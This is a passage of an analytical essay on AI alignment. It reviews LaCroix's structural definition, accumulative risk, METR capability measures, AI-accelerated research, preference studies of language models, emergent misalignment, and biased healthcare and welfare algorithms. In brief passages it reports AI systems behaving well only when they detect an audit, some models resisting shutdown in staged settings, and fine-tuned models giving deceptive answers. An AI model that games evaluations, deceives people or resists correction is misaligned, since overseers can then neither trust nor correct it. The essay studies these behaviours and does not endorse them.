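- *Hidden information*, or adverse selection, is something the agent knows about itself before the deal. A job applicant knows how skilled she is, for example, but the employer doesn't.
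- *Hidden action*, or moral hazard, is behaviour the principal can't observe. Someone who orders groceries online can't see the grocer choosing the food closest to its expiry date.
- *Non-verifiability* means that both parties know what happened but can't prove it to anyone else. A homeowner and a decorator may both know that he skipped a coat of paint, but the contract won't protect her if she can't convince a court.

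In the economists' idealised model, conflicting interests cause harm only when information is missing. But missing information can cause failure even between people who want the same thing. Suppose the principal picks a number, and both win a prize only if the agent guesses it. The agent will probably guess wrong, even though their interests are identical.

In 2022, LaCroix claimed that alignment problems in AI have exactly this structure, so missing information is their real cause too. His 2026 paper, *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, revises the claim. An employee has her own interests, but a program has only the objective function it is given, which is the mathematical quantity it is built to optimise. Nobody can write an objective function that captures everything people want, so a bad one can cause trouble by itself. The later view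 is better, because a hospital program that uses cost as a stand-in for medical need will treat some patients unfairly even if everyone involved can read the formula.

### The definition and its three axes

The 2026 paper defines the value alignment problem as one that comes from interactions in which a human principal delegates a task to an AI agent. It can arise under either of two conditions:

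- the agent's objective function doesn't match the true objective of the principal or principals;
- the principal and the agent don't have the same information.

Neither condition requires the agent to be intelligent or to want anything. LaCroix also intends the definition to cover a class of problems, so he thinks it is a mistake to talk of "solving" alignment once and for all.

LaCroix then describes three axes along which a system can be more or less misaligned. The *objectives axis* measures how well the objective function captures what the principal wants. The *information axis* measures how well people can observe, understand and check the system. The *principals axis* is the range of people whose wishes are at stake, since most systems affect many people who want different things. He uses *shareholders* much more broadly than usual, to mean those who build, sell, regulate or use a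 system, and calls those it affects its *stakeholders*. The two groups often overlap, but he expects the most serious misalignment where they don't.

LaCroix's main example is predictive policing, in which a police force uses a program to decide where to send patrols. The force wants to reduce crime, but nobody can observe future crime, so the program uses past arrests as a proxy. Those arrests partly reflect where the police have been. Suppose two districts have the same amount of crime, but the force has always sent 60 of its 100 officers to the first and 40 to the second. If each officer makes one arrest a week, there will be 60 weekly arrests in the first district and 40 in the second. A program that assigns officers in proportion to arrests will keep this split forever, even though the districts have equal crime. A program that moves ten officers a month to whichever district has more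 arrests will leave the second district with none after four months. LaCroix quotes the sociologist Ruha Benjamin, who calls predictive policing a "crime production algorithm".

That is a fault in the objective, and gaps in information help conceal it. The police make many arrests where the program sends them, which looks to them like success. The developers know how the program weighs the records, but the residents don't. A resident stopped three times in a month can't find out whether the program sent the officers.

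The principals axis concerns the residents' position more generally. The police force commissioned the program and can change it, while the people in the heavily policed district bear most of the harm and have the least power to correct the program. Even a program that did exactly what the force wanted might serve the residents badly.

LaCroix calls the axes orthogonal because correcting one fault can leave the others in place. If the force replaced arrest records with a survey of crime victims, the objective would improve, but residents still couldn't inspect the program. Publishing the code would let them inspect it without giving them any say over the patrols. The remedies can also conflict. A more accurate model may be harder to understand, and considering the residents' wishes gives the designers more objectives to reconcile.

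### Aligned enough, for whom, and at what cost

If a program can suit the police and harm the residents, whether it is aligned has no single answer. Many researchers would reply that it should follow the values of humanity, but LaCroix thinks this target is useless because the more people one counts, the fewer values they all share. If each person accepted 90 out of 100 detailed rules, and their objections were independent, two people would share about 81 rules, ten people about 35, and fifty people fewer than one. Real objections tend to cluster, so real people would agree on more. But the values that nearly everyone accepts, such as justice and welfare, are too abstract to program.

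In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) reviewed 94 papers on value alignment. They found that 91% named no particular group whose values a system should follow, 79% didn't define values, and 82% used preferences as a stand-in for values, typically by having a person or another AI model choose the better of two answers.

The last figure may exaggerate how much the whole field relies on preferences. Smart and colleagues sampled papers through 2024 that cite four influential works, most of them about training models on preferences. The readers also agreed only about 75% of the time on whether a paper defined values. Even allowing for a lot of error, the results support LaCroix's complaint that the question of whose values to follow gets too little attention.

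LaCroix expects alignment to become harder as systems become more general, are used in more settings and affect a wider range of people. He calls this the scaling hypothesis for value-aligned AI and presents it as a claim about structure, not a theorem. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, is comparatively easy to align because its task is precise and few people have a direct stake in how it works. A chatbot that teaches children, gives medical advice and drafts speeches is harder to align because its users disagree about what a good answer is. The hypothesis gives LaCroix a reason to worry about more capable systems whether or not they would resist being shut down.

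He also argues that for complicated objectives, nobody can measure how misaligned a system is, even in principle. His reason is that if designers could reliably measure the gap between a proxy and the true objective, they would already have used that measure to build a better proxy. This goes too far, because people can often tell that a proxy is bad without having a good one to replace it. For example, a survey of crime victims might be too slow and expensive to direct daily patrols, but if run once a year, it could show that two districts had equal crime and very unequal policing.

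LaCroix is more convincing when he says that somebody must still decide how much error to tolerate. He would therefore ask whether a system is aligned enough, for whom, and what must be given up to align it. Engineers can't settle this alone, because the answer depends on who has the authority to choose the objective and who can challenge it, so he calls alignment a matter of governance. Regulators and liability law can restrict the objectives that companies pursue, audits and incident reports can spread information, and public consultation can widen the group whose interests count. In the policing case, a city council might order a yearly survey of victims, give an outside auditor access to the program, and let residents vote on whether to keep it.

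Gabriel and his colleague Geoff Keeling have suggested that alignment might depend mostly on fair procedures, so that a system could count as aligned if the people it affects accept how its objectives were chosen. LaCroix agrees that this would reduce conflict over authority, but points out that it wouldn't repair a bad proxy or make an opaque system easier to check. For example, residents could approve of the vote and still get a program that relies on misleading arrest records.

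Smart and colleagues object to the economic theory on which much alignment research depends, and they trace part of that dependence to the principal-agent framework. In their view, economics treats people as individuals who calculate how best to satisfy stable preferences, and ignores how communities form and change their values. Most of this criticism doesn't apply to LaCroix, who doesn't believe that anyone can add up or precisely measure people's values. But his definition still refers to a principal's "true objective", which implies that the principal has one before delegating the task. Residents might work out what they want from the police only during the consultation he recommends. Since he accepts that people's understanding of their values changes, "true objective" describes his own position poorly.

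### Harm without delegation

Nyrup fully accepts the objectives axis but has doubts about the other two. On the information axis, he points out that human agents usually know more about their own conduct than the principal does, as the mechanic knows which repairs were unnecessary. An AI system may have no information about its own behaviour, or may be unable to use it as a person would, so the comparison with economics risks treating the system as a human being.

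LaCroix could answer that the important gaps are between people, such as the company that sells a policing program and the residents who live with it. He discusses such gaps at length in his 2026 paper. But his definition puts the information gap between the principal and the AI agent, so he would have to reword it to give this answer.

Nyrup's second objection concerns people who take no part in any delegation. LaCroix includes environmental damage and the exploitation of workers under the principals axis. Nyrup imagines a child who dies in a mine that supplies minerals for microchips, and who never used any technology made from them. He thinks a central part of the injustice is that she had no place in the delegation.

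LaCroix might reply that the principals axis should reveal this, since the person who died was a stakeholder whom everyone ignored. But the mine would have been just as dangerous if the minerals had gone into washing machines. Mine inspections might have saved her, but a better objective function or a more transparent model would not have, so calling her death a failure of AI alignment directs attention to the wrong remedy.

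Nyrup thinks LaCroix has found a real and useful class of problems that come from delegating tasks to AI systems, but considers "the value alignment problem" too narrow a name for it. He would use that name only for the objectives axis. He admits this may be a quibble about terminology, but the choice of name affects how well LaCroix answers the charge of speculation. If every harm connected with AI counts as misalignment, the problem concerns existing systems by definition. Nyrup's narrower version gives a more convincing answer, because a program that uses arrests as if they measured crime is misaligned in the ordinary sense that researchers on superintelligence also use.

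### What disappears with the superintelligent agent

In 2022, LaCroix classed loss of control as a kind of misalignment. He added that alignment comes first, since even narrow programs can be misaligned, while control becomes a problem only with much stronger AI. The claim about control fits badly with his later work. Whether people control a system, like whether it is aligned, depends on which people one means. The residents of the heavily policed district can't switch off the program today, and if the council has signed a five-year contract, perhaps it can't either.

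A more serious loss is the distinction between strategic behaviour and opacity, which means that people can't see what a system is doing. On LaCroix's account, AI systems have no values of their own, so misalignment comes from imperfect proxies and never from the system's will. Hidden action then counts as a form of opacity. But strategic behaviour needs a different remedy. Giving an auditor more access will help if she doesn't understand a program, but if a system behaves well only when it detects an audit, repeating the audit will just produce more good behaviour.

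The structural definition covers a system that recognises a test and changes its conduct, since the principal lacks information about what the system does, but it doesn't distinguish this system from a program that is merely hard to interpret. The economic comparison works best for a system of this kind, which resembles the dishonest mechanic much more than the policing program does. Nyrup's objection about self-knowledge would also mostly not apply to it. LaCroix, however, mainly applies the economic theory, which was developed for strategic agents, to systems that don't act strategically.

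The redefinition also barely addresses errors that people can't undo. Governance relies on correction through complaints, audits and revised rules, and LaCroix wants systems that people can contest and realign as their values change. This suits the policing program because the council can eventually withdraw it, but in Bostrom's scenario the first serious mistake might leave nobody able to correct it.

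LaCroix recognised this in 2022, when he repeated Wiener's warning about machines that people can't interrupt. He also said that the higher the stakes, the more closely a system's values must match people's. In his 2026 paper, however, he says that perfect alignment is impossible for sufficiently complex systems. Together, these claims suggest that nobody should build a very powerful machine that people couldn't correct. He comes close to saying so when he tells researchers to ask whose interests determine whether a system "should exist at all". Governance could still deal with a superintelligence, but it would have to happen before anyone built one.

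### From small harms to catastrophe

LaCroix drops the superintelligent agent, along with most of the talk of extinction. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, keeps the extinction risk but doesn't require the agent. Her *decisive* hypothesis is the familiar one, an abrupt catastrophe caused by superintelligent AI. On her *accumulative* hypothesis, smaller disruptions build up and weaken society's ability to recover, until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse.

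She uses systems analysis, the study of how connected parts affect one another, to describe this process in four stages. A small disturbance occurs, spreads through connected systems, grows as its effects reinforce each other, and pushes the whole past a threshold. One of her examples of reinforcement is a government that uses AI to watch its citizens. They resist, so it watches them more closely, and democratic institutions weaken with each round.

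Kasirzadeh's main illustration is a thought experiment set in 2040. Forged videos and personalised propaganda have made rational public debate nearly impossible. Criminals use networks of household devices to attack power grids, surveillance is almost universal, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Society might be able to manage any one of these problems, but together they leave it fragile. Kasirzadeh argues that this view can reconcile the two camps, since work on manipulation or surveillance would also reduce existential risk.

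The idea of a slow catastrophe is older than Kasirzadeh's paper. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) notes that in 2002 Bostrom himself described a "whimper", an existential risk that might take a long time to play out. Kasirzadeh's contribution is to connect slow catastrophe with the harms that critics of the superintelligence picture already study.

The best support for this connection comes from finance. Vredenburgh (2025), in *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle*, points out that no single powerful bank creates a financial crisis. Before the last major crisis, banks had spent decades reducing the cash they held in reserve. A bank that ran short could borrow from another, so the system seemed sound until reserves were too low everywhere.

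Vredenburgh argues that accumulating risk would remain even if technical progress stopped tomorrow, because it comes from the widespread use of connected systems and not from any one system's power. There might also be no useful warning accident, since a system of this kind can absorb shocks until it reaches its tipping point. She recommends something like the stress tests that central banks use to see how banks would cope with a sudden shock. Ordinary caution may not be enough, because each new use of AI adds very little risk. A regulator who judged new uses one at a time might approve them all, even if the total risk was dangerous.

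The comparison shows that damage can build up unnoticed, but economies recover from financial crises, so it doesn't show that the damage from AI would become permanent. That depends on how fast societies repair it. Suppose AI does 4 points of damage to a country's institutions each year, and the country repairs a tenth of the existing damage. The total can never exceed 40, because at that level repairs would cancel out the new damage. If AI does 6 points a year instead, the limit rises to 60. If the country would collapse at 45 points, it survives in the first case but collapses in the fourteenth year in the second.

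Kasirzadeh leaves the setting of thresholds to later research, so her hypothesis gives no way to tell which case the real world resembles, which makes it hard to refute. A decade without a collapse would be consistent with it, and so would a period of recovery, since she allows for temporary ones. Forged videos, surveillance and job losses are much easier to observe than a superintelligence, but the final step to irreversible collapse is about as speculative as Bostrom's.

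Her scenario also includes small laboratories that use AI to develop deadlier pathogens. One such pathogen could cause a catastrophe without any accumulation, even in a society whose institutions were working well.

The link between present harms and extinction is therefore plausible for some harms and weak for others. Kasirzadeh accepts that not every social risk has existential implications. Attacks on power grids and the loss of trustworthy information could clearly make a society less able to cope with a crisis. Discrimination in hiring can damage people's lives for decades without making society less able to cope. Critics who adopted her argument to win more attention for present harms might regret it, because a funder who ranked harms by their contribution to collapse would put a biased hiring program near the bottom, even though the wrong it does to applicants is reason enough to correct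 it.

*What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) makes a more modest argument that avoids this difficulty. It uses "accumulative" for risks such as flattery, manipulation and loss of privacy, which grow through repeated everyday use of AI, whether or not they end in collapse. The harm can build up even if no single conversation with a chatbot breaks a rule. The paper argues that these risks deserve sustained attention, as existential ones do, and suggests that they may get less of it because a specific catastrophe is easier to imagine and describe.

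## Tests of existing models

The argument for fearing a superintelligent agent depends on a machine that is very capable and pursues its own goals. Researchers can now test language models for both traits, which they could not do when Bostrom wrote *Superintelligence*.

### Measuring capability by the length of a task

METR, a nonprofit, measures capability by the length of the tasks a model can finish. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues, 2025) introduced its measure, the 50% time horizon. METR pays skilled people to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It runs each model six times on every task, then fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the time people needed. The horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which that chance is 50%. A model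 with a two-hour horizon should succeed in about half of its attempts at tasks that take a skilled person two hours, though the model usually works much faster.

Kwa and colleagues put the horizon of o3, an OpenAI model from April 2025, at around 110 minutes. Citing a report in The Information, Faisal (2026) writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that by the autumn of 2026 GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week. If a working week is 40 hours, that is about 22 times o3's horizon, or between four and five doublings in 17 months, which fits the doubling time of 3.6 months that Faisal gives.

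These figures are easy to misread. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the people who set the times were new to each task, so someone who already knew the project might need far less time. The tasks are also tidier than most real work, with clear instructions and answers that a computer can mark. Success also varies widely among tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, but on tasks of roughly that length, it succeeded every time at about a third, failed every time at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

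Multiplying a task's length by the same factor doesn't always add the same difficulty either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

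The trend in time horizons is more reliable than any single estimate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for errors in the human completion times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error as large as the usual spread between individuals would shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 40-hour horizon could be anywhere from about 17 to 92 hours.

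METR's original tasks gave unreliable results above 16 hours, so the November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added longer tasks and some that need judgment. Models did much worse on the tasks that need judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and that METR's staff considered none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A likely reason is that reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics.

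These test results are only indirect evidence about superintelligence, which would have to outperform the best people in practically every field. A model with a one-year horizon on METR's tasks might only be able to do what a competent engineer could do in a year. But a machine would need to be able to plan over many steps and break into computers, among other things, to escape human control, so the tests are more relevant to that risk than to whether models meet the definition of superintelligence. They also make it hard to argue that progress has stalled.

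### AI that helps to build AI

I. J. Good predicted an intelligence explosion without data on whether machines could do research on machines. Two companies now publish such data. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that coding agents completed 46% of its two-to-four-hour research tasks by themselves in October 2026, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. The agents were good at monitoring training runs (79%) but poor at writing the code that runs finished models for users (25%). The Russian article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) adds that OpenAI's staff credited people with most of the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and thought they were still better than the agents at choosing what to investigate, though one doubted this would last.

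Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that such records show that METR's chart badly exaggerates what AI can do in real work. The gap is large. If agents fail at slightly more than half of OpenAI's two-to-four-hour tasks, their 50% horizon on OpenAI's work is probably no more than about three hours, compared with a working week on METR's tasks. But OpenAI warns that its staff may have changed which tasks they hand over as the models improved. The success rate would understate the agents' progress if staff passed on harder jobs each month, and overstate it if they learned which jobs suit the agents.

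Anthropic's public estimates of AI's effect on its research were cautious at first. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the company told the public that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more in its September technical report on a new model, Claude Opus 5.5.

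METR examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's range as 1.3 to 3 times. On Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores, the rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

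METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause and attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, with a lot of uncertainty. If that means 80% of the extra speed, then AI alone raised the pace from 1 to about 1.7, and something else added the other 0.2. Anthropic could therefore truthfully say that its pace had nearly doubled and that AI hadn't doubled it. Still, its August statement made the effect sound smaller than it was in its private figures. Brinsa reports that METR used those figures to calculate an acceleration of 1.97 based on one indicator.

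Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to verify, but said that publishing the causes of the speed-up could help others go faster (statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). Some of the remaining evidence is weak. In informal polls, employees reported being about 12 times as productive with the best internal model, but METR largely discounted this estimate. In May, METR (2026) had already objected to Anthropic's use of a staff survey in an earlier risk report, partly because people find it hard to estimate such effects accurately.

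The index may also be misleading. It covers tasks that are easy to check, and Infobae notes METR's warning that progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look faster. OpenAI's records show a much smaller change. On its internal version of a similar index, its models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with an industry trend of about 14 since late 2024. The two figures cover different models and periods, but a company undergoing an intelligence explosion ought to be outpacing the industry by more than that.

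Even a doubled pace needn't lead to an explosion, because the pace might stay at the new level. One year of data from one company isn't enough to tell whether it will keep rising. Thezvi assumes it will in an extrapolation he calls naive, which puts fully self-improving AI perhaps less than a year away. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months but said it wasn't confident about this. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that human researchers remained in control of the process and used AI mostly as an assistant.

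In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the company's July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but thinks they may already have crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning. Rapid self-improvement is still unproven, but companies and their reviewers now argue about measurements of it.

### Whether a model's choices fit together

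Goals are harder to measure than task lengths. One way to measure them is to ask a model to choose between many pairs of outcomes and check whether its choices are consistent. An agent that prefers tea to coffee, coffee to water and water to tea, for example, has no consistent aim that explains its choices.

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested the preferences of 23 language models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as "You receive a pet parrot" or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They then gave each model pairs of these descriptions and asked which it preferred, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They presented each pair in both orders, in case a model favoured whichever option came first.

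They then tried to explain all of a model's answers with a utility function, which assigns each outcome a number for how much the model values it. Because models sometimes contradict themselves, each outcome gets an average utility *μ* and a variance *σ*², and the chance that the model prefers *x* to *y* is

Φ((*μ*ₓ − *μ*ᵧ) / √(*σ*ₓ² + *σ*ᵧ²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If one outcome has an average utility of 1 and another 0, and both have a variance of 0.5, the formula predicts that the model will pick the first about 84% of the time.

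This worked better in larger models. Cycles like the one with tea and coffee made up less than 1% of the sampled triples in the largest models, whereas coin tosses would produce 25%. The researchers also asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, and the largest models named the option they had given the highest utility more than 60% of the time. Using simple statistical tools, the researchers could also estimate the utilities from a model's internal activity.

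Some of the apparent values were disturbing. GPT-4o's answers implied that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life and that it valued its own well-being above a middle-class American's.

Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in language models "in a meaningful sense". Their results count against the idea that a model's stated preferences are just noise, but a consistent ranking isn't yet a goal. A model trained on a vast amount of human writing will rank a child's recovery above a child's death because people do, and its answers will be consistent to the extent that the writing is. The model also loses nothing by answering "A" or naming a painting. The argument about superintelligence depends on a machine *acting* on its preferences across many situations, and a questionnaire provides little evidence of that.

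### When the wording changes

Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who devised the off-switch game with Russell and others, later helped test how much results of this kind depend on the questionnaire. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) gave five leading models 180 opinion-survey questions that people in 15 countries had already answered. They changed only the layout, by reversing the order of the options or asking for an option's number instead of its text. This often shifted a model's answers by more than the standard deviation between countries, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1.

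In another test, the models rated job applicants' cover letters, which GPT-4o had rewritten to express contrasting cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism. Asking a model to give its reasons before its rating changed some of its preferences considerably. Attempts to make models answer like people from a particular country largely failed. Even with the better of two methods, the average gap between the models' answers and people's answers was almost twice the gap between people in different countries.

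Khan and colleagues then retested the finding about human lives. When they gave GPT-4o a four-point scale that forced it to favour one country, it ranked the countries unequally, much as Mazeika and colleagues had found. When they added a fifth option, "No preference", the model chose it for every pair.

In defence of the original result, Mazeika and colleagues had already noted that a model might deny valuing one country's people over another's if asked directly, and training could have taught GPT-4o to say "No preference" as a polite response. Khan and colleagues also tested only one model in this experiment and calculated its preferences differently. But an exchange rate of ten lives to one should reflect a strong preference, and it would be odd for a strong preference to vanish completely when a neutral answer is available. It seems more likely that the forced choice exaggerated a slight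 preference. Giving the model a task, such as sending rescue helicopters to different countries in a simulation, would provide better evidence than either questionnaire.

The criticism doesn't refute the whole study. Mazeika and colleagues averaged over the order of the options, so reversing a list can't explain the consistency they found across 500 outcomes. Khan and colleagues accept that preferences may be stable in some narrower circumstances. They recommend that researchers publish their plans before running an experiment, as many social scientists do, so they can't pick the wording that gives the most striking answer.

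### Means, power and changes of goal

Mazeika and colleagues also tested whether models value some things as a means to others. They wrote 20 small scenarios, each with two starting points and two possible outcomes. One starting point might lead to the good outcome 70% of the time and the other only 20%. If the good outcome is worth 10 to a model and the bad one 0, the starting points should be worth 7 and 2. Larger models' ratings came closer to this pattern, and the effect disappeared when the researchers used unrealistic probabilities.

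This is roughly what one would expect of a system that understands cause and effect. There is less evidence for the more contested claim of instrumental convergence, that most goals would favour gaining power. The researchers scored each outcome by how much power it would give an AI and compared the scores with the models' utilities. Models moderately favoured non-coercive power, and this preference was no stronger in more capable ones. More capable models tended to be strongly averse to coercive power, with some exceptions. These results fit Gallow's doubts about power-seeking better than they fit Bostrom's thesis. But developers train models to sound harmless, so a model might give the same answers whatever it would do with real power.

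Mazeika and colleagues also described futures in which a model's preference between two outcomes had reversed, and asked the model how it valued those futures. Larger models were more opposed than smaller ones to reversals of their strongest preferences. This weakly supports Bostrom's prediction that capable agents would want to keep their goals, although Mazeika and colleagues say it doesn't show that current models actively resist such changes. Other researchers have found that some models resist being switched off in some staged settings.

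### Narrow training with broad effects

A model's apparent values can also change by accident. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues took models already trained to be helpful and fine-tuned them, or trained them further, on examples in which the answers contained insecure code without disclosing the flaws. The models then gave hostile or deceptive answers to some questions unrelated to code, an effect the researchers called emergent misalignment. The effect didn't appear when the requests in the training examples said the insecure code was for a computer security class. The flawed code alone therefore wasn't enough to cause it, and the models seem to have learned something from the apparent intention behind the code.

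In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried different training schedules, hoping to find one that taught the narrow task equally well but left the model better behaved. They found no strong example. They also recorded models' internal activity on the test questions before the narrow training, and could use it to predict how misaligned the answers to different questions would be afterwards. The outcome therefore depends partly on what the model was like before that training.

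These experiments are good evidence for the value alignment problem in its broad sense. An engineer who fine-tunes a model for one job can't assume that its behaviour elsewhere will stay the same, and unexpected changes can do damage even if the model isn't superintelligent. The experiments are weaker evidence for the idea of an agent with a fixed purpose. Zhang and colleagues describe the misalignment as uneven across questions, whereas a model that had acquired a single malicious goal would presumably pursue it more consistently.

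### The comparison with talking apes

*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), by Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, argues that some research on AI "scheming", the covert and strategic pursuit of misaligned goals, is repeating the mistakes of the 1970s, when several teams tried to teach language to apes. A chimpanzee called Nim learned to make many signs, but Herbert Terrace, who led the project, concluded after studying the recordings that Nim was mostly copying his teachers. Summerfield and colleagues argue that the ape researchers attributed too many human traits to the animals, relied too heavily on anecdotes and description, and lacked a strong theory. They urge AI researchers to avoid all three faults.

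Some of this criticism doesn't apply to the studies of preferences. Mazeika and colleagues used thousands of comparisons instead of a few memorable conversations, and they had a theory of what consistent preferences should look like. The first charge applies more strongly to their work, since calling GPT-4o "selfish" on the basis of forced choices attributes a human trait to it that the evidence doesn't establish.

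Defenders of this research have two good replies. The first is that AI models are much easier to study than chimpanzees. Researchers can run the same model thousands of times, change a single word of the question and examine the model's internal activity, so they can find their own mistakes quickly. Khan and colleagues cast doubt on a striking result by adding just one option. The second is that a model can do harm without having goals in the human sense. A company loses its records even if the agent that deleted them was imitating a villain from a story.

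The second reply justifies testing for dangerous behaviour, but it does not justify predicting what a model will do next from goals it may not have. Somebody who thinks a model wants power should expect it to seek power in unfamiliar situations too, even when the prompt does not suggest a story about a power-hungry machine. If somebody instead thinks the model is playing a role, they should expect its behaviour to change when the prompt suggests a different role. Researchers could write down both predictions in advance and test them, which would also supply some of the theory that Summerfield and colleagues find missing.

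## Harms and failures recorded in use

The experiments on language models took place in conditions that researchers chose, while the critics' evidence comes mainly from systems that hospitals, governments and companies have used on real people. The harm such a system does may come from a loss of control, misalignment or both, or from something else, such as the decision to use a computer for the job at all. The critics and the alignment researchers are studying the same problem if most present harms come from misalignment, but if few do, alignment research will do little to help the people the critics care about.

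### A program that predicted cost instead of illness

Many American hospitals offer extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments, to patients with complicated illnesses. This care is expensive, so hospitals use software to find the patients who need it most. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the most widely used products. By industry estimates, health systems apply such tools to about 200 million people in the United States each year.

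The program takes a patient's insurance records for one year, including age, sex, diagnoses, medicines and costs, but not race. From these it predicts how much the patient's care will cost the following year. At the hospital in the study, the program automatically put forward patients with scores in the top 3% for extra care. It referred anyone above the 55th percentile to a doctor, who decided whether extra care would help.

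The cost predictions were about equally accurate for both races. Among patients with a middling score, for example, Black patients went on to cost an average of $5,147 and white patients $4,995. But among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost an average of $1,801 a year less than white patients. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that this is because poor people find it harder to get to a doctor or take time off work, Black patients trust the health system less, and some doctors treat them differently.

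A program that predicts cost correctly will therefore rank a typical Black patient below an equally sick white patient. At the score that triggered automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8.

The researchers simulated a correction by replacing healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of Black patients among those automatically selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

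They also trained three new programs on the same kind of records, changing only what each one had to predict. The table describes the 3% of patients whom each program ranked highest:

| Trained to predict | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
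| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients. The simulated share was higher still, at 46.5%, probably in part because the simulation used patients' actual illnesses, which a working program would have to predict.

Regulators in New York told the manufacturer, Optum, to stop using the program or produce evidence against the study, according to Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias*. UnitedHealth, which owns Optum, thanked the researchers for confirming that the model was "highly predictive of cost". This was not in dispute. UnitedHealth added that hospitals were supposed to rely above all on the doctor's knowledge of the patient.

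The study had already tested that defence and found that the doctors corrected only a small part of the bias. Of the patients who entered the scheme, 19.2% were Black. The share would have been 18.3% if patients with similar scores had been picked at random, and 26.9% if those with the worst predicted health had been picked.

Optum privately repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million of its own patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. It then worked with the researchers on a new target that combined health with cost, which cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. The test used existing data, so it doesn't show how many more patients later got help. Optum and the researchers planned to build the improvement into a future version.

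The case has since become a standard example for researchers. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* uses it to study which facts about patients such a program should include. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* uses it to test AEquity, a tool for detecting a misleading target, and reports that a sample of 1,024 patients was enough. A hospital could run a check of that size before buying such a program.

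This was a failure of alignment in the ordinary sense, because the program maximised its accuracy in predicting a poor proxy. It was not a failure of control, since the hospital could have dropped the program, the doctors could have overruled it, and the manufacturer could change the target once it understood the problem. But they had no reason to act while the program looked accurate by the usual measure.

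Even so, whether the program was misaligned depends on whose aims count. Obermeyer and colleagues accept that the extra care was partly meant to save money, and an insurer interested only in spending might have been satisfied with the program. Cynthia Burghard, an industry analyst quoted by Fierce Healthcare, asked whether the fault lay in the tool or in how hospitals used it. She also said the tool was a set of rules, not AI. If she is right about the technology, the case shows that this kind of misalignment requires little intelligence.

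### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair welfare check

Dutch authorities had already harmed innocent people by using biased algorithms to look for benefit fraud, according to Trouw's *The story behind Amsterdam's abandoned efforts to use AI*. Amsterdam tried to do better with Smart Check, a program that estimated which welfare applications were worth investigating. After a high score, investigators could demand the applicant's bank statements, summon them to a meeting or visit their home, though the score did not mean rejection.

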